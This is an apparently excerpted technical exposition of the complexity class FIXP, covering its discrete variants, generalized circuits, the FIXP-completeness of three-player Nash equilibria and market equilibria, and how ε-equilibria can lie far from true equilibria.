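Finite information about y then gives finite information about x. For example, √3 is at least 1.7 exactly when y is at least 0.7, and we can approximate √3 to within ε by approximating y to within ε and adding 1. In general, "x ≥ r?" becomes "y ≥ (r − b)/a?", with the inequality reversed if a is negative, and an error of ε/|a| in y becomes an error of ε in x. Finding the first few bits of x from those of y takes more care, because multiplying by a power of 2 only moves the binary point, but multiplying by 3 can change every bit. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore keep the coefficients in their own reductions to powers of 2.

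With a more powerful rule for recovering x from y, a good approximation of y may not give a good approximation of x. Suppose x is 1 when y ≥ ½ and 0 otherwise. If y is exactly ½, no approximation of y, however close, is enough to determine whether x is 0 or 1. A continuous rule can also fail by requiring too much precision. A circuit with 50 squaring gates can compute 2^(2^50), and if x is y multiplied by this number, we need about 10^15 correct bits of y to get even a rough estimate of x.

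The restriction turns out not to exclude any problems from FIXP. Batziou and colleagues prove that the class stays the same if an arbitrary algebraic circuit G computes the way back, at least for problems whose domains are unit cubes. Suppose the solutions of Y are the fixed points of F. Define a new function on pairs of points by

H(y, z) = (F(y), G(y)).

At a fixed point of H, y is a fixed point of F and z = G(y), so z solves the original problem. Reading off z is an SL-reduction with a = 1 and b = 0. Because G is part of H, an approximate fixed point of H already contains an approximation of z, so there is no need to compute one from an approximation of y.

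### From real answers to finite ones

A solution to a problem in PPAD or TFNP is a string, and an irrational vector is not. Etessami, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium*, conclude that FIXP is not directly comparable with these classes. It makes no sense to ask whether FIXP itself lies inside PPAD. One can ask this about the discrete versions that Etessami and Yannakakis define, one for each of their three kinds of finite information:

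| Class | Input besides the instance | Task |
|---|---|---|
| FIXPa | a rational ε > 0 | Give a rational point within ε of some solution in every coordinate |
| FIXPpc | a whole number k | Give the first k bits after the binary point of each coordinate of some solution |
| FIXPd | a rational number r | Say whether a chosen coordinate is at least r |

The suffixes in FIXPa, FIXPpc and FIXPd stand for approximation, partial computation and decision. An algorithm for FIXPa counts as fast if its running time is polynomial in the length of the instance and in log(1/ε), which is roughly the number of correct bits. For FIXPpc, the running time may be polynomial in k. All three classes lie in PSPACE.

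The three tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, even for constant functions. Take a circuit of s gates that starts from 0 and 1 and only adds, subtracts and multiplies. It computes an integer N between −2^(2^s) and 2^(2^s). No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for telling whether such an integer is positive, a problem that goes by the name of PosSLP. Now square ½ a total of s + 1 times to get t = 2^(−2^(s+1)). The product tN is then at most 2^(−2^s) in size. Consider the function on [0, 1] whose value is always

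F(x) = ½ + tN.

Its only fixed point is ½ + tN. Approximating this to within ε is easy, because ½ is close enough unless ε is less than 2^(−2^s), and for such a small ε the algorithm has enough time to compute N in full. But the first bit of the fixed point is 1 if N ≥ 0 and 0 if N is negative. Finding that bit, or comparing the fixed point with ½, is therefore as hard as finding the sign of N.

If we replace ½ by 1/3, the bits become easy to compute as well. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101…, and adding tN does not change the first k bits until k is nearly 2^s, when there is again enough time to compute N. Comparing the fixed point with 1/3 still requires the sign of N.

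As with equilibria, an answer to a FIXPd problem is correct if it is true of at least one solution. For example, the function F(x) = x² on [0, 1] has the fixed points 0 and 1. If the question is whether x ≥ ½, "yes" is true of 1 and "no" is true of 0, so both answers are correct.

Etessami and Yannakakis use graph colouring to show why a stricter rule would be a mistake. Suppose a solution is any colouring of a graph in which neighbouring nodes have different colours. We can easily find one by giving every node its own colour, but deciding whether *some* solution uses at most three colours is NP-hard. Under the rule for FIXPd, anyone who has found a solution can answer by checking that solution.

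If there is only one solution, comparisons are enough to find its bits. For example, √3 − 1 is at least ½, less than ¾ and at least ⅝, so its binary expansion begins 0.101. If there are several solutions, the rule allows the answers to different comparisons to refer to different solutions. The function F(x) = x² has fixed points at 0 and 1, so "x is at least ½" and "x is less than ¾" are both acceptable answers. Together they place x between ½ and ¾, where F has no fixed point.

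### Changes that leave the class the same

Definitions of FIXP vary slightly. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026) leaves out the root gates, and Etessami and colleagues leave out division too. These definitions all give the same class.

Some gates are redundant for simple reasons. Subtracting b is the same as adding −1 times b, and min(a, b) equals −max(−a, −b). With a square root, even max is unnecessary, since

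max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + √((a − b)²)/2.

The shape of the domain does not matter much either. Every domain may be a unit cube, or every domain may be a unit simplex, the set of non-negative vectors whose coordinates add up to 1. To move from a polytope D to a cube, we first put D inside a large box and choose a point c well inside D. If a point x of the box lies outside D, we pull it straight towards c until it reaches D, and then apply F. If D consists of the points satisfying a_i · x ≤ b_i for every i, the point we reach is

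π(x) = c + (x − c)/θ(x), where θ(x) = max(1, max_i (a_i · x − a_i · c)/(b_i − a_i · c)).

For example, let D be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let c be (¼, ¼). For the point (1, 1), the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 gives θ = (2 − ½)/(1 − ½) = 3, so the point moves to (½, ½), on the long side of the triangle. Points in D have θ = 1 and stay where they are. The new function maps the whole box into D, so all its fixed points lie in D, where it agrees with F. Rescaling the box to a unit cube is an SL-reduction. A flat polytope, such as a simplex, needs a projection before this construction.

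The same idea works when the domain is a ball with rational centre and radius r. Here θ is the larger of 1 and the distance from the centre divided by r, which a circuit can compute with a square-root gate. A linear change of coordinates turns an ellipsoid into a ball, and the circuit can compute this change itself.

The other results rest on the FIXP-completeness of finding an equilibrium in three-player games. Any problem in FIXP, including one whose circuits take roots, SL-reduces to finding such an equilibrium. The equilibria are the fixed points of Nash's function, which uses no roots, so FIXP without root gates is just as large. For example, a circuit on [1, 2] can ignore its input and use a root gate to output √2, but F(x) = x/2 + 1/x has the same fixed point without a root gate.

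Nash's function is also a formula, so Etessami and Yannakakis conclude that formulas are enough to define the class. This is more surprising, because formulas can be far longer than circuits for the same function. A circuit can square x 50 times with 50 gates, but a formula has to repeat an intermediate result each time it is used, so x would appear more than 10^15 times. Extra coordinates avoid this repetition. If a function sends (x, y, z) to a point whose second and third coordinates are x² and y², then every fixed point has y = x² and z = x⁴. Each formula stays short because the fixed-point condition makes y equal to the intermediate result x², which the next formula can then use.

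Division is also unnecessary. Etessami and Yannakakis use only addition, multiplication, max and rational constants to construct another function whose fixed points are the equilibria of a game. In the √2 example, we can replace x/2 + 1/x with x + (2 − x²)/4, which rises from 1.25 to 1.5 on [1, 2] and still has √2 as its only fixed point there.

### Circuits with feedback

In an algebraic circuit, each gate uses only earlier gates. A *generalized circuit* drops this rule, so its gates may form loops. Each gate stands for an equation, and the task is to give every gate a value between 0 and 1 so that all the equations hold. Results outside this range count as 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A solution always exists because the right-hand sides of the equations form a continuous function from a cube to itself.

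Four gates are enough for √3 − 1:

| Gate | Equation | Value in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| a | a = x² | 0.5359 |
| p | p = 1 − a | 0.4641 |
| c | c = 1 − x | 0.2679 |
| x | x = min(1, p + c) | 0.7321 |

The value of x cannot be 1, because then p and c would both be 0, and so would x. So x = p + c = 2 − x² − x, which rearranges to the earlier equation x² + 2x − 2 = 0.

Loops can also replace division by a whole number. If a gate receives u and its own output y, and computes y = max(0, u − y), then y must equal u/2. Shimizu divides by any whole number q with a similar loop, y = u − (q − 1)y.

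Defining FIXP with generalized circuits is equivalent to the original definition. One direction is immediate if an algebraic circuit can compute the gates, since a solution is then a fixed point of the function formed by the right-hand sides of the gate equations. For the other direction, Batziou and colleagues start with a FIXP-complete problem on the unit cube whose circuits have no division gates and whose gate values all lie between 0 and 1. They give every gate its own coordinate and feed the outputs back in as inputs. A fixed point of the new function lists all the gate values of the original circuit at one of its fixed points. Each coordinate of the new function is a single gate with at most two inputs, so the new circuit has only one layer.

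According to *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions*, solving a generalized circuit exactly is FIXP-complete even if the circuit contains only the three kinds of gate in the table: 1 − u, min(1, u + v) and u². The same holds for 1 − u, doubling (capped at 1) and multiplication. To prove that a problem is FIXP-hard, one therefore only has to simulate the three gates in either set.

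Squaring is often the hardest to imitate. Shimizu proves that the gate 1/(1 + u) can take its place, alongside gates that add rational multiples of their inputs and a constant, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. To square x, first compute

s = ¾ · (1/(1 + (1 + x)/2) + 1/(1 + (1 − x)/2)) − 1,

which equals x²/(9 − x²). Then 9 · (1 − 1/(1 + s)) is exactly x². For x = ½, s is 1/35 and the result is ¼. Every gate along the way has a value between 0 and 1.

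*On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* shows that if each equation only has to hold up to a small constant error, the problem is PPAD-complete even without a squaring or reciprocal gate. The gates 1 − u and min(1, u + v) are enough. With these two gates, the problem is still in PPAD when the equations must hold exactly, because the part of FIXP whose circuits multiply only by constants equals PPAD.

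## Why is finding a three-player equilibrium FIXP-complete?

Finding an equilibrium of a game with three or more players is FIXP-complete because this problem and the problem of finding a fixed point of an algebraic circuit reduce to each other. The equilibria of a game are the fixed points of a function that a small algebraic circuit can compute, so the problem belongs to FIXP. Conversely, any algebraic circuit can be turned into a three-player game whose equilibrium probabilities are scaled-down copies of the values at the gates. Etessami and Yannakakis proved both directions, of which the second is harder.

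### Equilibria as fixed points

Nash's first proof, from 1950, used Kakutani's theorem about functions whose values are sets. His 1951 paper instead used Brouwer's theorem and the explicit function described earlier, whose fixed points are exactly the equilibria. This proof relies on the fact that a player's gains from switching to each pure strategy, counting losses as negative gains, average to zero when weighted by the player's own probabilities.

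These gains are polynomials in the probabilities. With k players, a circuit needs about k gates per entry in the payoff table to compute the expected payoff of every pure strategy, and a few more per strategy to compute the gains and the final fractions. Since Nash's function also meets the two conditions in the definition of FIXP, the problem is in FIXP for any number of players.

### Bringing every gate value between 0 and 1

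For the other direction, we take any problem in FIXP and assume its domain is a unit cube. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so to turn the circuit into a game, Etessami and Yannakakis first rewrite it to keep its gate values in that range without changing its outputs.

They begin by replacing max and min with square roots, using the earlier formula for max and a similar one for min. Next, they postpone all divisions to the end by storing each value as a numerator and a denominator:

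p/q + r/s = (ps + rq)/(qs), (p/q) · (r/s) = (pr)/(qs), (p/q) ÷ (r/s) = (ps)/(qr).

Because p and q could both be negative, the circuit computes roots of even order by taking the roots of pq and q², whose quotient is the root of p/q.

To get rid of negative numbers, they store each numerator and denominator as a difference p⁺ − p⁻ of two non-negative numbers. Sums and differences are easy to form from the parts, and products follow the rule

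(p⁺ − p⁻)(r⁺ − r⁻) = (p⁺r⁺ + p⁻r⁻) − (p⁺r⁻ + p⁻r⁺).

Before taking a root, the circuit subtracts the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻ from both. One of them becomes zero, so the circuit can take the root of each separately. At each output, it divides the absolute value of the numerator by the absolute value of the denominator. This gives the right answer because the original output was never negative. The circuit still contains some subtractions and divisions by 2, but none has a negative result.

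The values may still be huge. For some d that is polynomial in the length of the circuit, they all lie below 2^(2^d). Squaring ½ a total of d times gives t = 2^(−2^d), and the circuit multiplies every input and constant by t. A few repairs then keep every value at t times its old size:

- Sums and differences need no repair.
- A product comes out as t²ab, so the circuit divides it by t.
- Before taking a k-th root, the circuit multiplies the operand by t^(k−1).
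- Before an inner division, the circuit multiplies the numerator by t. In the final divisions at the outputs, t cancels.

The order matters, because dividing by t before multiplying could give a value above 1.

For example, suppose a gate multiplies 3/2 by −½ in a circuit whose values all stay below 4. Then d = 1 is enough, and t = ¼. Written as differences, the factors are 3/2 − 0 and 0 − ½. Their product is 0 − ¾, where ¾ is 3/2 times ½. After scaling by t, the gate for that multiplication multiplies 3/8 by 1/8 to get 3/64. A second gate divides this by ¼ to get 3/16, which is ¾ times t.

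### Ten players for any number of gates

Etessami and Yannakakis use a game with ten players, whatever the size of the circuit. The more obvious game would have one player per gate, whose probability of playing one of two strategies is the gate's value. Its payoff table would be exponentially large, because each additional player doubles the table's size.

Three of the players, A, B and C, store the values. Each has a *block* of two strategies, "q" and "not q", for each gate q. If the circuit has N gates, the player should choose q with probability q/N and not q with probability (1 − q)/N, where q also stands for the gate's value. With N = 100, the gate with value 3/64 gets probabilities of 3/6,400 and 61/6,400.

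Player A computes each value, and B and C copy it. The copies are necessary because a player's incentives depend only on the other players' probabilities, and an expected payoff can multiply two probabilities only if they belong to different players. Player A computes ab through a payoff that multiplies B's copy of a by C's copy of b. The same method computes a².

Two more players, D and E, help to enforce the gates. They each have 3N blocks, one for each pairing of a gate with player A, B or C. Each of these five players also has an opponent, for ten players in all. If there are no root gates, the payoff table has 2,592 · N^10 cells. For N = 100 that is about 2.6 × 10^23 cells, but the table's size is still polynomial in N.

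### Equal shares for all blocks

The opponents make each player divide probability equally among the blocks by playing a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. Player A's opponent names one of A's blocks. If A has chosen the same block, A receives a bonus M and the opponent loses M. The bonus is more than 6N times the absolute value of any other payoff to A.

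Suppose A chose some blocks more often than others. The opponent would then never guess the most likely blocks, since guessing a less likely block gives the opponent a higher expected payoff. There are at most 3N blocks, so the opponent must guess one of the less likely blocks with probability at least 1/(3N). Choosing that block would earn A an expected bonus of at least M/(3N), which is more than twice as large as any of A's other payoffs. A would therefore never choose the most likely blocks, which earn no bonus. This is a contradiction, so A must choose all blocks equally often. The same argument applies to B, C, D and E.

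The bonus is the same for both strategies in a block, so it does not affect the choice between q and not q.

### A small game for each gate

The polynomial game of Bubelis determines that choice. It makes a player choose 0 with probability α, where α is the only root of a polynomial f between 0 and 1, provided f(0) ≤ 0 and f(1) ≥ 0. Here A takes that player's role, with q in place of 0 and not q in place of 1, while D and E take the roles of the two players who choose numbers. A, D and E receive payoffs from this game only when all three choose blocks for the same gate. Because the blocks have fixed probabilities, this shrinks the payoffs of q and not q by the same factor.

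For a linear polynomial c₀z + c₁, A gets nothing for q. For not q, A gets c₀ if D chooses 0 and c₁ if D chooses 1. The coefficients need to depend on the values of other gates, but a payoff table contains fixed numbers. The mixed strategies of B and C provide this dependence. B plays a with probability a/N, so a payoff of −N that A receives only when B plays a is worth −a on average. Similarly, a payoff of −N² that A receives only when B plays a and C plays b is worth −ab.

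| Gate | Polynomial in z | A's payoff for "not q" if D chooses 0 | A's payoff for "not q" if D chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant c | z − c | 1 | −c |
| c · a, for a constant c | z − ca | 1 | −cN if B plays a |
| a + b | z − (a + b) | 1 | −N if B plays a or b |
| a − b | z − (a − b) | 1 | −N if B plays a, N if B plays b |
| a · b | z − ab | 1 | −N² if B plays a and C plays b |
| a ÷ b | bz − a | N if B plays b | −N if B plays a |

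All other payoffs for not q are zero, and a + a counts as 2a. The polynomial for a k-th root is z^k − a. In that block, D and E choose numbers from 0 to k. A's payoff for not q is 1 if D chooses 0, and −N if D chooses k and B plays a. To copy a value a from A, players B and C use the polynomial z − a, and the payoff of −N depends on whether A plays a.

In the example, the gate multiplies 3/8 by 1/8 and N is 100. B plays the strategy for 3/8 with probability 3/800, and C plays the one for 1/8 with probability 1/800. The payoff of −10,000 is therefore worth −10,000 · 3/640,000 = −3/64, and the polynomial is z − 3/64. Within this block, D's probabilities for 0 and 1 are in the ratio 3/64 : 1, which makes them 3/67 and 64/67. Not q then earns A

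3/67 − (3/64)(64/67) = 0,

the same as q. E is also indifferent and chooses 0 and 1 equally often. For the next gate, which divides by t = ¼, the polynomial is z/4 − 3/64, and its root is 3/16.

Etessami and Yannakakis first used different gadgets for different operations. They later switched to the polynomial game because it handles all the operations and has a unique equilibrium when the value lies strictly between 0 and 1. They use the same gate games to show that approximating an equilibrium is at least as hard as SQRT-SUM and PosSLP.

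### Feeding the outputs back

The circuit still has input variables, so we replace each input x_l, wherever it appears in a gate, with the gate that computes the l-th output. The gates now form loops, so we can't evaluate them one after another. A game can still encode them, because all the equilibrium conditions have to hold at the same time.

In any equilibrium, let x_l be N times the probability that A plays the l-th output gate. Each block has a total probability of 1/N, so x_l lies between 0 and 1, and the original circuit can run on the input x without dividing by zero. If we go through the circuit's gates in order, the gate games force each stored value to equal the value that the circuit computes from x. The stored value for the l-th output gate is x_l, so the circuit's l-th output is also x_l, and x is a fixed point.

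Every fixed point also comes from an equilibrium. Let A, B and C store the gate values at the fixed point, and let D and E play an equilibrium of each gate game. The opponents then guess a block slightly more often if its gate game has a lower payoff, which makes all the blocks equally good. The bonus M is large enough to make this possible.

### From ten players to three

Bubelis showed in 1979 how to turn a game with any number of players into a three-player game. Player 1 in the new game has one strategy for each strategy of each original player. Multiplying player 1's equilibrium probabilities by the number of original players gives an equilibrium of the original game. Etessami and Yannakakis use this result without repeating the construction. A game with a moving counter, which resembles the polynomial game, also gives these properties.

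The ten original players become roles 1 to 10. Player 1 names a role and one of its strategies. Players 2 and 3 each name a list of strategies, one for each of the first few roles. The list may be empty or a full profile covering all ten.

Think of player 2's list as the position of a counter. If the list covers the first k − 1 roles and player 1 names strategy j of role k, the counter moves to the list with j added at the end. From a full profile, the counter always moves back to the empty list. Otherwise it stays where it is. The payoffs are as follows:

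- Player 3 gets 1 for naming the list that the counter moves to, and loses 1 for naming the list that it leaves.
- Player 2 gets 1 for naming the same list as player 3.
- Player 1 gets 1 for naming role k if player 2's list covers exactly the first k − 1 roles. If player 2 names a full profile, player 1 gets the amount that role k would gain in the original game by switching from its strategy in the profile to the one that player 1 named.

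In equilibrium, the counter must arrive at each list as often as it leaves. Player 3's expected payoff from naming a list is the probability that the counter arrives there minus the probability that it leaves, and these payoffs add up to zero. Suppose they are not all zero. Then the highest payoff is positive, and player 3 names only lists with that payoff. Player 2 names only lists that player 3 names, so all of player 2's lists have positive payoffs. A list that player 2 does not name cannot have a negative payoff, because the counter never leaves it. The sum would then be positive, which is a contradiction.

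Let a_k(j) be the probability that player 1 names strategy j of role k, let a_k be the total for role k, and suppose for now that every a_k is positive. Let b be player 2's probability for a list. For a list that covers the first k roles, with k < 10, the balance of arrivals and departures is

b(s₁, …, s_(k−1)) · a_k(s_k) = b(s₁, …, s_k) · a_(k+1).

For a full profile, the right-hand side is just b(s₁, …, s₁₀). Multiplying these equations together shows that player 2 names a full profile s with probability

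r · x₁(s₁) · x₂(s₂) ⋯ x₁₀(s₁₀), where x_k(j) = a_k(j)/a_k,

and r is the total probability of all full profiles. Apart from the factor r, this is the probability of s when the ten roles randomise independently. Player 2's list covers exactly k − 1 roles with probability r/a_k. Naming strategy j of role k therefore earns player 1

r · (1/a_k + the gain of role k from switching to j at x).

Within role k, player 1 uses only the strategies with the largest gain. The gains average to zero under x_k, so the largest gain is zero. This holds for every role, so x is an equilibrium of the ten-player game. All ten values of r/a_k must then be equal, or player 1 would drop a role. Each a_k is therefore 1/10, and x_k(j) = 10 · a_k(j).

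Player 1 cannot leave out any role in equilibrium. If it did, the counter would get stuck just before an omitted role, and player 2's lists would all be at such points. Player 1 would then earn nothing, but could earn something by naming a role where the counter is stuck.

An equilibrium x of the ten-player game gives an equilibrium of the three-player game in which player 1's probabilities are x divided by 10, player 2's are chosen to satisfy the balance equations, and player 3 names all lists equally often. If we leave roles with a single strategy out of the lists, there are fewer than twice as many lists as full profiles, so the size of the new payoff table is polynomial in the size of the old one.

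Feige and Talgam (2010) point out in *A Direct Reduction from k-Player to 2-Player Approximate Nash Equilibrium* that no such transformation to two players can preserve exact equilibria. A two-player game with rational payoffs has a rational equilibrium, and rescaling that equilibrium would give a rational equilibrium of the original game, which may have none. However, they give a direct transformation to two players for a form of ε-equilibrium in which players use only strategies whose payoffs are within ε of the best. It relies on small games that multiply approximately, even though all their payoffs are linear in the other players' probabilities.

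### What the reduction preserves

Let y_l be the probability that player 1 of the three-player game names A's strategy for the l-th output gate. Then

x_l = 10N · y_l

is a coordinate of a fixed point of the original function. Other gate values scale in the same way, so 3/64 appears as a probability of 3/64,000 in the three-player game when N is 100.

This is an SL-reduction, so the exact problem is FIXP-complete, the comparison version is complete for FIXPd, and the strong approximation version is complete for FIXPa. Approximating x_l through the game takes only about log₂(10N) more bits of precision. For FIXPpc, the scaling factor, here 10N, has to be a power of 2. Etessami and Yannakakis add unused gates until N is a power of 2, say 2^m, and add six players with one strategy each before compressing the game, which makes the factor 16N = 2^(m+4).

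Yannakakis calls the three-player problem complete "in all senses". Games with more players are just as hard, because one can add players with only one strategy to a three-player game.

The reduction need not match equilibria with fixed points one to one, since several equilibria may give the same fixed point. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) achieves an exact match for *anonymous* games, in which payoffs depend on how many of the other players choose each strategy but not on who they are. It converts a circuit of G gates, of only three kinds, into a game with at most 12G + 2 players and three strategies per player. Rational scaling and shifting then turns the set of equilibria into the set of circuit solutions. As in the ten-player game, a player's total probability on two strategies is fixed, and the way the player divides it between them represents a value.

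### Equilibrium prices

Etessami and Yannakakis give a second FIXP-complete problem, which comes from economics. In an exchange economy, agents bring goods to a market, sell them at the going prices and buy the goods they prefer. The *excess demand* g_i(p) is the amount by which demand for good i exceeds supply at prices p. Only relative prices matter, so we can make them add up to 1. The agents spend exactly what they earn, which gives Walras's law:

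Σ_i p_i · g_i(p) = 0.

Prices are in equilibrium if no good has positive excess demand. The problem is to find such prices, given algebraic formulas or circuits that compute the excess demands.

The problem is in FIXP because the equilibria are the fixed points of the function that sends

p_i to (p_i + max(0, g_i(p))) / (1 + Σ_k max(0, g_k(p))).

This is Nash's function with prices in place of probabilities and excess demands in place of gains. The proof is the same, except that Walras's law replaces the fact that a player's gains average to zero.

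For hardness, Etessami and Yannakakis use a formula that Hirofumi Uzawa published in 1962. Given a continuous function f from the unit simplex to itself, define

g(p) = f(p) − c(p) · p, where c(p) = (Σ_i p_i f_i(p)) / (Σ_i p_i²).

The factor c(p) is chosen to satisfy Walras's law. If p is a fixed point of f, then c(p) = 1 and all excess demands are zero. Conversely, suppose that no excess demand is positive. By Walras's law, goods with a positive price then have zero excess demand. For a good with price zero, g_i(p) = f_i(p), which cannot be negative, so its excess demand is also zero. Hence f(p) = c(p) · p. The coordinates of p and f(p) each sum to 1, so c(p) = 1 and p is a fixed point.

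With two goods, let f(p₁, p₂) = (1 − p₁²/2, p₁²/2). At equal prices of ½, f is (7/8, 1/8) and c is 1, so the excess demands are 3/8 and −3/8, which means the first good is too cheap. The only equilibrium has p₁ = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732 and p₂ = 2 − √3 ≈ 0.268.

A three-player game leads directly to an economy with explicit formulas. Give each pure strategy its own good, and aim for a total price of 1/3 for each player's goods, so that a probability is three times a price. At other prices, let P_i be the total for player i's n_i goods, and set

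x_ij = (p_ij + max(0, 1/3 − P_i)/n_i) / max(1/3, P_i).

These are always valid probabilities, and they equal 3p_ij when P_i = 1/3. The function f applies Nash's function to them and divides the result by 3. Every fixed point of f has P_i = 1/3, so the fixed points are exactly the game's equilibria with each probability divided by 3. Uzawa's formula then turns f into excess demands whose equilibrium prices are the fixed points of f.

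## How far can an almost-equilibrium be from a true one?

In a four-player game, an ε-equilibrium can be as far from the only Nash equilibrium as two strategy profiles can be from each other, even when ε is smaller than 10^(−300). Finding an ε-equilibrium is in PPAD for any number of players, whereas finding a point close to a Nash equilibrium is FIXPa-complete for three or more. People call both tasks "approximating an equilibrium", but with three or more players an ε-equilibrium may give no information about where the Nash equilibria are.

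### Two ways to measure an error

Let x* be a fixed point of a function F. There are two natural ways to say how wrong another point x is:

|F(x) − x|, the distance that F moves x,

|x − x*|, the distance from x to the fixed point.

Distance here means the largest difference in any coordinate. A point x is a weak approximation if F moves it by less than ε, and a strong approximation if it lies within ε of some fixed point. According to *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2021), PPAD typically captures weak approximation, while FIXP captures strong approximation on an ordinary Turing machine.

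Whether a point is a strong approximation depends only on where the fixed points are, but whether it is a weak one also depends on the function. For example, G(x) = x + (F(x) − x)/1000 has the same fixed points as F but moves every point only a thousandth as far.

The two errors can differ enormously. Take the function that sends three numbers x, y and z between 0 and 1 to

(x − x²/2, y + (x − y²)/2, z + (y − z²)/2).

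The results are again between 0 and 1. A fixed point must satisfy x² = 0, y² = x and z² = y, so the only one is (0, 0, 0). But the function moves the point (1/16, 1/4, 1/2) by only 1/512, all in the first coordinate. If we continue the pattern to ten coordinates, there is a point that is ½ away from the only fixed point, but which the function moves by only 2^(−1025), or about 2.8 × 10^(−309).

### A point near a fixed point hardly moves

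In the other direction, a strong approximation is a good weak one, provided the function does not stretch distances too much. Etessami and Yannakakis call a family of functions *polynomially continuous* if, for every instance and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 with polynomially many bits such that points closer than δ have images closer than ε. This holds if each function stretches distances by a factor of at most 2^q, where q is polynomial in the instance size.

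Choose δ so that points closer than δ have images closer than ε/2, and suppose x lies within both δ and ε/2 of a fixed point x*. Since F(x*) = x*,

|F(x) − x| ≤ |F(x) − F(x*)| + |x* − x| < ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

For example, F(x) = 1 − x²/2 has the fixed point √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73205. The point 0.73 is about 0.002 from it, and F(0.73) differs from 0.73 by less than 0.004.

For polynomially continuous functions, then, weak approximation reduces to strong approximation, at the cost of polynomially many extra bits.

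### Why weak approximation is in PPAD

Scarf's walk through coloured triangles works in any number of dimensions. We also need F to be *polynomially computable*, which means that a Turing machine can evaluate it at rational points in polynomial time. (Some functions with small algebraic circuits do not qualify.)

Any polytope fits inside a simplex, so assume the domain is the set of points with d + 1 non-negative coordinates that add up to 1. Cut it into tiny simplices whose corners have coordinates that are multiples of 1/N. Colour each corner v with the index of a coordinate that F reduces. If v is not a fixed point, such a coordinate exists because the coordinates of v and F(v) have the same sum. If v is a fixed point, use the index of its largest coordinate.

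A corner whose coordinate j is zero never gets colour j, since F cannot make that coordinate smaller. Sperner's lemma then guarantees that some tiny simplex has all d + 1 colours.

Now make the grid so fine that, within any tiny simplex, neither the points nor their images differ by more than η in any coordinate. Let y be a point of the simplex with all the colours. For each coordinate i, some corner v has F(v)_i ≤ v_i, so

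F(y)_i − y_i ≤ (F(y)_i − F(v)_i) + (v_i − y_i) ≤ 2η.

No coordinate of y rises by more than 2η. The changes sum to zero, so no coordinate falls by more than 2dη. Choosing η = ε/(2(d + 1)) therefore makes y a weak approximation. By polynomial continuity, N has only polynomially many digits, although the number of tiny simplices is exponential.

We can find this simplex by walking through doors, as in two dimensions, except that a door is now a face with exactly the colours 0 to d − 1. Any simplex on the way that lacks colour d has one of the other colours twice, so it has two doors. Etessami and Yannakakis use a version by Harold Kuhn, in which an extra layer of simplices around the domain provides a known starting point.

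End-of-Line also requires a direction for every edge. Scarf's algorithm stores the face it entered by, but in a PPAD graph each node's predecessor and successor must be computable from that node alone. Adding the entry face to each node's description would create two copies of every node, including the starting point, and the second copy of the starting point would be an end of a path that is easy to find but useless as a solution. In two dimensions, we can instead direct each edge so that someone walking along it has the corner coloured 0 on the left of every door. In higher dimensions, Etessami and Yannakakis compare the order of the colours on the shared face with the order of the coordinates that change along the simplex's edges, and choose the direction according to whether these two permutations have the same sign.

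### When a small movement does mean closeness

A function is a *contraction* if it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor β < 1:

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ β|x − y|.

Such a function has exactly one fixed point x*. For any x,

|x − x*| ≤ |x − F(x)| + |F(x) − F(x*)| ≤ |F(x) − x| + β|x − x*|,

and therefore

|x − x*| ≤ |F(x) − x| / (1 − β).

On the interval from 1 to 2, F(x) = x/2 + 1/x is a contraction with β = ½, and its fixed point is √2. F moves 1.4 to about 1.4143, a distance of less than 0.015, so we know without computing √2 that 1.4 is within 0.03 of it.

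If 1 − β is at least 2^(−q) for some polynomial q, finding a point within ε of x* takes only about q more bits of precision than finding a point that F moves by less than ε. Strong approximation is then in PPAD too, even if the fixed point is irrational. Etessami and Yannakakis use this argument for Shapley's stochastic games.

It does not work for Nash's function, which is polynomially continuous and polynomially computable but not a contraction. A contraction has only one fixed point, and Nash's function for the stag hunt has three, one at each equilibrium.

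### ε-equilibria and Nash's function

The ε-equilibria of a game correspond to weak approximate fixed points of Nash's function. In its formula, (x_j + g_j)/(1 + G), G is the sum of the player's gains. Multiplying out gives

F(x)_j − x_j = g_j − F(x)_j · G.

In an ε-equilibrium every gain is at most ε, so if no player has more than n strategies, the function moves each probability by at most (n + 1)ε. In the stag hunt, choosing the stag with probability 0.13 gives a 0.035-equilibrium, and the function moves that probability by 0.029.

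The converse takes more work, because a strategy that a player almost never uses has little effect on the average payoff. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that a profile is an ε-equilibrium, for ε ≤ 1, if the function moves it by less than

ε² / (4c²n³),

where c is 1 plus the largest difference between any player's highest and lowest payoffs. Squaring ε only doubles its number of bits, so the two problems are equivalent up to polynomial time. As weak approximation is in PPAD, so is finding an ε-equilibrium, for any number of players.

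### A costless mistake at the greatest possible distance

It is easy to construct an ε-equilibrium that is far from any Nash equilibrium. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* gives an example in which every player has two strategies, one that always pays ½ + δ and one that always pays ½. If everyone uses the worse strategy, nobody can gain more than δ by switching, but in the only equilibrium everyone uses the better one.

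In that example, δ appears in the payoff table, so an algorithm can read it and choose a smaller ε. Etessami and Yannakakis construct games in which the critical number is far too small to appear in the table.

They start with a circuit that squares ½ repeatedly. After ten squarings the value is

t = 2^(−1024) ≈ 5.6 × 10^(−309).

One more gate computes 2t, bringing the total to 12. The reduction from circuits to three-player games turns these gates into a game in which player 1 plays strategies 1 and 2 with probabilities t/120 and 2t/120. This game has only one equilibrium, because the circuit has no feedback and every gate value lies strictly between 0 and 1.

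Now add a fourth player, who also chooses between 1 and 2 and receives a payoff of 1 for making the same choice as player 1. The other players' payoffs do not depend on the fourth player, so they play as before. Choosing 1 earns the fourth player t/120 on average, and choosing 2 earns 2t/120. In the only equilibrium, the fourth player always chooses 2.

Suppose the fourth player always chooses 1 instead. The other three still have no reason to deviate, and the fourth could gain only t/120, or about 4.6 × 10^(−311), by switching. The profile is therefore an ε-equilibrium with ε = t/120. But it gives probability 1 to a strategy that has probability 0 in the only equilibrium, which is the largest possible difference.

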